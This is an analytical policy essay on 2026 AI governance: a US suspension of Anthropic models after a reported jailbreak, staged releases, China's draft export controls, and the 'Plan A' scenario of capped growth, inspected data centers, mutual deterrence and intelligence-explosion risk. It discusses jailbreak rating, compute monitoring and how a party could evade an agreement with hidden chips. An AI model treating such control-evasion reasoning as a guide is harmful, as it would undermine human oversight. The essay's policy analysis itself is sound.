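The best argument for the order is that officials couldn't know this on June 12. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and a successful bypass might have been the first of several. Officials could also reverse a suspension but not a major attack. If the order cost $190 million and a serious attack would have caused $19 billion in damage, lowering the chance of that attack by one percentage point would have justified the order.

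That argument supports a short emergency suspension while experts check a report, but it gets weaker once they find that other models can do the same thing. Anthropic was saying that other models could by the evening of June 12, but the controls did not end for another 18 days.

The official's other argument, that the government needed time to strengthen its defenses, doesn't fit the dates well. Defenders working at the speed in Commey's baseline would have about a 12% chance of deploying protection within 18 days. For the first two weeks, the order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had chosen, although it didn't affect earlier models.

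To avoid similar disputes, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks (ways to bypass a model's safeguards). The first criterion is marginal risk, or how much more a jailbreak lets someone do than existing tools do. The others are how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily someone could learn the technique. A score would give officials a reason to check whether other tools can do the same thing before ordering a recall, though it would not weigh the danger against lost economic output.

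### GPT-5.6: limits before release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, after a request from the government. Semafor describes them as government-approved partners. Developers had staged releases before, but this time officials influenced who got access first.

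Limiting access before a release is less disruptive than recalling a model afterwards, because no customer has built anything on it yet. But customers still have to wait, and Axios reported that OpenAI called government reviews of this kind unsustainable.

The request was voluntary only in a narrow sense. S&P Global reports that Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process in Trump's executive order. A developer that had just seen Anthropic lose its two newest products would probably find it hard to refuse. Spencer Fane argues that such orders make the voluntary system coercive in practice.

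Officials said their approach served both growth and security. Lutnick said his department had approved Fable 5 in a way that would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", and a department spokesman told Semafor that two weeks of work had kept the country ahead while safeguarding its security. An official told Axios that Trump wanted innovation to continue. None of these statements included an estimate of the output lost or the harm prevented.

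Even a crude estimate of the cost of delay would have helped. If government testing delayed every new frontier model by 30 days, US firms would always be about a month behind. If a full year's lag costs $60 billion, a month's lag would cost about $5 billion a year. The real cost would be lower if developers shared models with the government during their own final tests, which happen anyway. Officials could then compare that cost with the flaws their testers expected to find.

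### China's proposed limits

Reuters reported on July 7 that Chinese officials had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to AI models. The talks covered both open and closed models, according to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026). *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (Trivium China, 2026) suggests that Beijing wanted the kind of influence over dangerous models that Washington was acquiring.

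On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries formally proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a large model's weights and private source code would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests. The table uses ChinaTalk's count of the models each test would have covered in October.

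| Test | Chinese models it would cover |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations of training | None released so far; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Among the global top ten | Unclear, since a ranking could measure performance, usage, safety or training efficiency |

The scope is still uncertain. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the parameter and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", a broad legal category covering information whose leak could threaten national security or economic stability. ChinaTalk describes the tests without that condition. The parameter test alone could soon cover many leading models, as Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

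The draft would prohibit some exports outright. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), these include powerful agents for defense systems and AI that can write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure and evading detection.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Putting a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, although a Chinese company that owned the servers could qualify for an automatic licence. Weights that a developer has already published would be exempt.

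Lutnick's June order restricted hosted access to models that a US company could monitor, whereas the Chinese ministries' draft would leave hosted access open and supervise transfers that let foreigners run a model themselves. The Chinese approach protects Chinese companies' technology and keeps more foreign use where a Chinese provider can see it.

China's proposed export controls may have little effect on open weights. The commerce ministry promised automatic licensing for open-source development, which would let exports proceed once a company had registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. If officials approve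 every application, they will know who is exporting but won't prevent any proliferation.

The proposal could even speed up proliferation for a while. ChinaTalk notes that the rule would not apply to published weights, which gives developers a reason to release large models before it becomes final. Registration became mandatory immediately, but the rest was still a draft when public comments closed on November 15. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described it as a proposal on December 3, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

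The commerce ministry warned that non-state actors could use AI to attack critical systems, but it also called AI a driver of "shared prosperity". It promised that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, though the reported statements don't include an estimate of lost sales or avoided harm. ChinaTalk interprets the registration requirement as a way for Beijing to collect data before it decides what to license. If so, officials may at least know how many exports a licence rule would affect before they adopt it.

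### India's position as a buyer

India depends on models that other countries can restrict. Its firms buy hosted access from US companies and download open weights from Chinese ones. When the US or Chinese government tightens its limits on access, Indian firms may lose output, but Indian officials have no say in the decision.

Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, according to Anthropic. If the US government issued another order like the one of June 12, most of these employees would presumably lose access to the restricted model unless US officials put the company on an approved list.

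China's draft AI export controls make it harder to follow the Indian lawyer Thomas Vallianeth's advice to diversify suppliers and host open-weight models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects Indian businesses to be unsure about future releases, deployment and commercial use.

An Indian bank could still use hosted Chinese models, but it would have to send its data to a Chinese provider. If it wants both a secure supply and control over its data, it has a strong reason to run open-weight models on its own machines, where no outside provider can monitor misuse. A restriction meant to improve monitoring in one country can therefore weaken it in another by making hosted services less dependable.

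Vallianeth and Shivam discuss business risk, not Indian government policy, and neither gives a figure for the possible losses. European officials and other US allies have similar worries; Semafor reports that they were frustrated to find themselves dependent on decisions in Washington. China may also become less appealing to buyers with these worries. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* notes that limits on open models could undermine Beijing's argument that its AI helps lower-income countries develop.

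### Security or protectionism?

Critics of both governments suspect them of citing security partly to gain economic advantage. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that China's proposal targets AI, solar power and biotechnology, industries where its advantage is growing. According to ChinaTalk, China's control list has become a set of technologies that other countries depend on and that Beijing can use as leverage. The draft would also require a licence for deals that give a foreign company control of covered Chinese technology. Beijing had already reversed one such deal, Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus.

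The commerce ministry replied that the revision is routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Chinese leaders also don't sharply separate the two motives. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security".

The proposal seems partly intended to protect Chinese industry, because some of its rules do not match the danger that officials cite. The proposed ban on technology for writing malicious code clearly addresses a real danger. The top-ten test is much less suitable, because a popular model can make the list without being dangerous, and a smaller model that is good at hacking can stay off it. The proposal also covers solar technology, which has nothing to do with AI misuse.

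Lutnick's order most directly harmed an American company, so it was not protectionism in the usual sense. But it would have let US citizens keep using the models if Anthropic could have identified which users were citizens, and the first institutions to regain Mythos 5 were all American. If officials mainly feared jailbreaks, nationality was a poor way to decide who should have access, because a US criminal can use a jailbreak just as well as a foreign one.

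Restricting access by nationality makes more sense if officials feared espionage. Semafor reports that the government worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A restriction on named companies would have addressed that concern more directly than a ban on all foreign nationals.

### Choices that favoured wider use

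The European Union, by contrast, postponed some of its AI rules through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The law delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system. It also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

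When the European Commission proposed the AI delay in November 2025, it argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready. It estimated that its wider package of digital reforms would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That is about 0.03% of one year's EU output, and it covers much more than the AI delay. The estimate doesn't measure how much more firms will produce or how much harm the earlier deadlines would have prevented.

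The postponement also carries less diffusion risk than the term "high-risk" suggests. Firms can use AI in sensitive decisions for longer before the new duties apply, so regulators may take longer to discover that a hiring system treats applicants unfairly. But the high-risk duties were not meant to stop people from getting a model that can break into computer networks, so delaying them might increase adoption considerably while doing little to spread dangerous capabilities.

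The United States restricted models by order in June but returned to voluntary commitments in September. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI. Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, expressing a preference for growth without weighing it against the spread of dangerous capabilities.

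An outside auditor could find weaknesses that a company had missed or hidden, and customers would keep their access during the audit. But the commitments concern how developers supervise themselves. Each company can still decide which customers get its strongest model, and the Commerce Department can still overrule that decision with another letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

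## Proposals for fast growth under monitoring

When officials restricted chips or models in 2025 and 2026, they mostly gave up some output to keep some control. A few researchers think governments could have fast growth and close monitoring together if they planned for both. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario to 2040 that the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published in July 2026. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Its growth rates, robot counts and prices are assumptions.

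Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers", but said that people have to avoid the risks if they want to benefit from the growth.

### The agreement behind Plan A

The group expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) to arrive in 2030 without decisive government action. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how two governments that don't trust each other could do this. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips through customer records, and move nearly all of them to data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

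Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training models and selling access to them in these data centers, but the models would have to stay below a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries would hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts and use models of that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Companies would also have to publish their methods and could not release the weights of more advanced models.

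In the first section's formula, broad access raises the number of users with the capability, the ceiling limits the harm each could do, and inspected data centers keep monitoring strong. Plan A therefore lets more people use AI for more work, but restricts how capable the models may be and in what form people may have them.

### Zones, caps and permits

Models as good as the best human experts could design and run factories, including factories that make more robots. Astral Codex Ten describes two dangers of the resulting growth. Unequal growth rates could quickly upset the balance of power. If the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the US economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's in ten years. Someone could also use the technology behind a cancer cure to make a biological weapon.

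The scenario therefore confines AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, with monitoring similar to that of the data centers. This resembles hosted access to a model. Inspectors from all the participating countries could count the robots and chips in a zone and check what its factories produce. Outside the zones, they would mainly have to look for unregistered robots and chips. But they would still need expert help to tell a plant that makes vaccines from one that could make a pathogen.

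The countries also limit the growth of robot and compute production to fourfold a year. Production could still rise 64-fold in three years, but no country could suddenly build an industry much larger than its rival's, and inspectors would know roughly how much new machinery to expect. The cap also limits how many robots a country would have available to rebuild its chip factories if the agreement collapsed.

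Officials set the cap on the number of robots, and a firm needs a permit for each one. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, describes governments auctioning the permits and using the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend. Suppose a permit costs $200,000. A drug factory that expects to gain $300,000 from another robot, after paying for the robot itself, will buy one. A warehouse that expects to gain only $120,000 won't, and if it already has a permit, it can profit by selling it to the factory. Trading therefore moves permits to the firms that expect to gain the most from robots.

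The price of a permit also shows how much output the cap prevents. If firms pay $200,000 for the right to use one more robot, raising the cap by 1 million robots would be worth up to $200 billion. Officials could compare that gain with the added risk.

### The scenario's numbers

The scenario allows the United States 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips in 2032. Robot permits cost on the order of $200,000 each, so all 80 million are worth $16 trillion, more than half of current US output. The government might collect less than that in one year. If permits lasted as long as the robots and there had been 20 million robots the year before, the government would sell 60 million new permits for $12 trillion, or about $35,000 for each of the roughly 340 million Americans.

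US output then grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, which would multiply it about 61-fold in seven years. Rodriguez and Cox give a similar rate, about 85% by 2032–33. They also describe a limit of one doubling a year on economic growth, which is a different measure from the fourfold limit on production. The scenario's economy grows 1.5% in nine days, as much as Penn Wharton expects AI to add by 2035.

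Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Astral Codex Ten says the dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, or about $540 trillion for the whole population. But a $35 trillion economy that grew by 80% a year for three years would reach only about $200 trillion. Astral Codex Ten adjusts its figures for extreme deflation and ties the dividend to computing power, so the $1.6 million can't be compared with an ordinary income.

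### Would the cap slow growth more than claimed?

The permit price of $200,000 looks low for an economy in which robots can do most jobs. A robot that worked around the clock might replace three people who each earn $50,000, so a firm would recover the price in 16 months. Firms would therefore bid much more for permits, unless wages fell sharply or robots were expensive to run. A higher price would mean that the cap was preventing more output.

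A simple model shows how much depends on everything other than robots and compute. Suppose both quadruple in a year while land, energy, regulation and human work stay as they were. Output then rises by a factor of 4^a, where a measures how much output responds to robots and compute:

| a | Growth in output from a fourfold increase |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.42 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 130% |

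If these two inputs account for all the growth, the scenario's growth rate requires *a* to be about 0.42. Nobody has measured *a* in an economy with expert-level AI. One otherwise sympathetic reviewer of the scenario expects growth of 30–60% a year, even with weaker restrictions than the group wants. Over seven years, that would multiply output by 6 to 27.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts the economics more fundamentally. He thinks the group moves too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable, legal to use and able to replace almost all labour. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group replies that it has argued for fast growth at length and that Krier doesn't engage with those arguments. Krier gives little evidence for a particular slower rate, but the group's detailed model can't show that its assumptions are right.

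*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that the plan would still make sense with much less growth. That is partly right. If robot production would only have doubled each year without the plan, a fourfold cap would not constrain it and permits would be almost free. But the zones and inspections would still cost money, and the permits would raise little revenue for the dividend, which is meant to maintain public support for the plan.

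### Who gets the permits, and what is a robot?

The scenario's permits would be so valuable that the United States and China would have good reason to fight over them. If each country had 80 million, moving one percentage point of the total from one to the other would transfer 1.6 million permits, worth $320 billion. No way of dividing them is obviously fair. Dividing them by population would give China about four permits for every American one. Dividing them by existing industrial robots would also favour China, which has more of them, while dividing them by existing compute would favour the United States.

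Trading permits wouldn't solve this. If firms could buy them across borders, the richer country could buy up industrial capacity and upset the balance the cap was meant to preserve. If firms could trade only at home, the original division of permits would determine each country's share of the world's robots.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the scenario for lacking a procedure to settle disputes between governments. When the two countries disagree about a new training method, the US president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell until they agree. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group would welcome a better structure, and that even a loose agreement would improve on the current situation. That may be true for rare disputes about research, but it is less convincing for permits, because the two governments would have to agree on new limits every year.

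They would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* points out that robots won't necessarily look like humans, and that factories won't always be designed around human workers. Suppose a firm replaces 50 humanoid robots with one assembly line that has 200 mechanical arms. If the whole line needs only one permit, firms will avoid the cap by building larger machines, and if each arm needs a permit, they will build fewer, faster arms. Officials could limit total power use instead, but that would penalize heavy industry and favour small machines, which may be just as dangerous.

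Chips are easier to count, but growth could make even that task larger. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that ordinary consumer chips can stay outside the system only while there aren't too many of them. If production seemed likely to roughly double, governments might have to cap them too, or have manufacturers redesign them so that nobody could train AI on them.

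### How much privacy would remain

Plan A would move most use of AI to data centers where governments could read what people ask and what the models answer. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the scenario allows 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that keep no data, 100 million for services with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion for use without any such protection. Fully private services would get about one millionth of the computing power.

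Plan A would extend the trade-off between privacy and monitoring to nearly the whole economy and let governments do the monitoring. Krier warns that a state could use the same equipment for repression. The group responds that the US government can already see what happens in data centers if it wants to, and that Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see more of what it sees. But a government with constant access to records has more power than one that must go to court for them, even if both could eventually get the same information.

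The group may be willing to give up some of this monitoring. In a reply to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, one author thought the plan would still work reasonably well with a much larger share of private use and no ban on open weights. Dropping the ban would be safest for models well below the capability ceiling.

### Why growth makes a breakdown more dangerous

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the computing power built under the Plan A agreement would make its collapse much more dangerous. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software and each improvement speeds up the next. Plan A holds back software while companies keep adding chips, so a government that broke the agreement could use all those chips at once.

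The scenario's total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. For a C-fold increase in compute, that gives:

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ C)

| Increase in compute | Speed-up | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 months |
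| 64-fold (three years at the cap) | 18 | 20 days |
| 100-fold | 25 | 15 days |
| 10,000-fold | 625 | 14 hours |

The fivefold estimate is uncertain, and extrapolating it to a 10,000-fold increase adds more uncertainty. But even a much smaller speed-up would leave governments less time to respond. Published research adds to the danger because a government that broke the agreement would already know the methods regulators had banned.

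In the scenario, the United States and China deter each other from cheating because each can destroy the other's computing power. The United States puts its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also stop working without regular coded messages from the other.

Davidson doubts that a government would carry out this threat. Suppose China discovers that the United States has secretly started an intelligence explosion. If China destroys the American data centers, it can expect to lose its own, which it would keep if it joined the race instead. The attack might not stop the United States, which could have copied its most advanced models elsewhere. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States, because in 2040 it has a little over half as much active compute but only a tenth as much in the reserves that would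 survive.

Growth makes the threat harder to carry out. Robots could rebuild the chip factories, so China would have to destroy the industrial zones too. If the US economy grew by 80% a year and all the new output came from the zones, the zones would produce 83% of US output after three years. A US president who retaliated against China's zones would risk losing most of the American economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems launch the attacks without human approval, but a false alarm could then cause the same destruction.

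His objection depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. If an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. If a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented the explosion, the plan could create the danger. By 2040, researchers would also have had ten more years to learn how to control AI, which might reduce the risk by more than the extra speed increases it.

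Davidson is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but leans toward an alternative in which governments halt chip production and chip factory construction and let software improve slowly. They could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, whereas destroying chips that firms already depended on would be very hard. But software leaks more easily than hardware, and software progress may lead to models whose reasoning people can't read. A fixed supply of chips would also limit how many AI workers firms could use, so it would probably reduce growth more than the fourfold cap.

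### Two stricter designs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligence a grave danger, proposed a stricter agreement in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research. People could keep using current, safe AI applications. The researchers accept that the world would lose beneficial capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would bear costs, but they think racing toward superintelligence would be worse.

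The AI Futures Project sketches a similar option, Plan S, a nearly complete pause of unspecified length. Major countries would ban AI research, and progress would slow at least tenfold. The group considers this the most promising alternative to Plan A but doesn't recommend it, because it expects the agreement to be unstable and hard to get support for. Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes his worry that people who use AI to solve the safety problem will probably settle on wrong answers. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, since it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

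| | Plan A | MIRI's agreement | Plan S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output forgone | Growth above the cap, and uses of AI above the ceiling | Benefits of more capable AI; current uses continue | Most benefits of further AI progress while the pause lasts |
| What inspectors must monitor | Chips, data centers, research, robots and industrial zones | Chips, training and dangerous research | Chips and nearly all AI research |
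| If someone cheats openly | The cheater may have vast computing power and needs only days or weeks | The cheater starts from less advanced AI and needs longer | Much the same as under MIRI's agreement |

The output lost under either stricter design depends on how much growth AI would otherwise have produced. Merali's estimate of progress between models implies that freezing AI at its current level would cost the United States about $60 billion in the first year and more than $400 billion a year after ten years. If the scenario's growth rates are right, the same freeze would prevent most of a 61-fold rise in output. The faster someone thinks AI could grow the economy, the more output they would expect to lose from a pause, but the more reason they also have to fear AI and want a pause.

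### What inspectors could see of research

Large data centers are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors can check their chips and monitor large training runs, although the equipment for doing this between rivals isn't ready. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one to two years to develop. IFP recommends that the US government coordinate building a fully verifiable data center and fund verification research.

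Research is harder to observe. A government could plausibly track the workplaces of the thousands or tens of thousands of researchers in Scher's estimate. If that cost $100,000 per person each year, an invented figure, monitoring 30,000 researchers would cost $3 billion a year, a twentieth of Merali's estimate for the cost of losing one year of model progress. But inspectors might miss the small experiments behind many new methods.

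The problems of enforcing a ban would therefore probably outweigh its financial cost. To find small experiments, governments might have to search offices and read researchers' messages, including those of people doing permitted work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian control, though they think current trends carry a greater risk of such control. A ban also needs a clear line between dangerous research and ordinary computer science, and researchers would disagree about where to draw it.

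Plan A avoids some of this by requiring companies to publish their research. A regulator can read a published method without searching offices, and outside experts can check the regulator's judgment. However, publication also gives the method to anyone with hidden chips. A ban on research would slow the spread of methods but require more intrusive monitoring.

### What a secret project could achieve

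A government could also cheat in secret, using the 1.5% of existing chips that inspectors might never find. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimates that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading labs had before the agreement. By the group's fivefold rule, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would then take about 11 years. Astral Codex Ten likewise reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade.

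Under Plan A, the hidden chips also become less important as the legal supply grows. After a 100-fold increase, they would make up about 0.015% of the world's computing power, and everyone else would have expert-level AI to help defend against the project. Under a long pause without new chips, the hidden chips' share would stay near 1.5%, and a breakthrough would give the project a much larger advantage, but there would also be fewer robots and data centers for it to take over. Some readers of the scenario would widen that difference by dismantling chip factories, which they think would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild.

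MIRI's agreement and Plan S avoid Davidson's problem only if they limit the total number of chips. If companies could keep adding chips to run existing models, a government that broke the agreement could switch those chips to training. A pause that restricts research but lets data centers expand might therefore last for years and still end in a very fast race.

Many people don't know which of these worlds they live in. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests that supporters and critics agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology could accept this because they don't expect the events to happen. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is favorable toward the idea but skeptical that anyone would keep the agreement, since AI developers have already passed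 many supposed red lines with little reaction.
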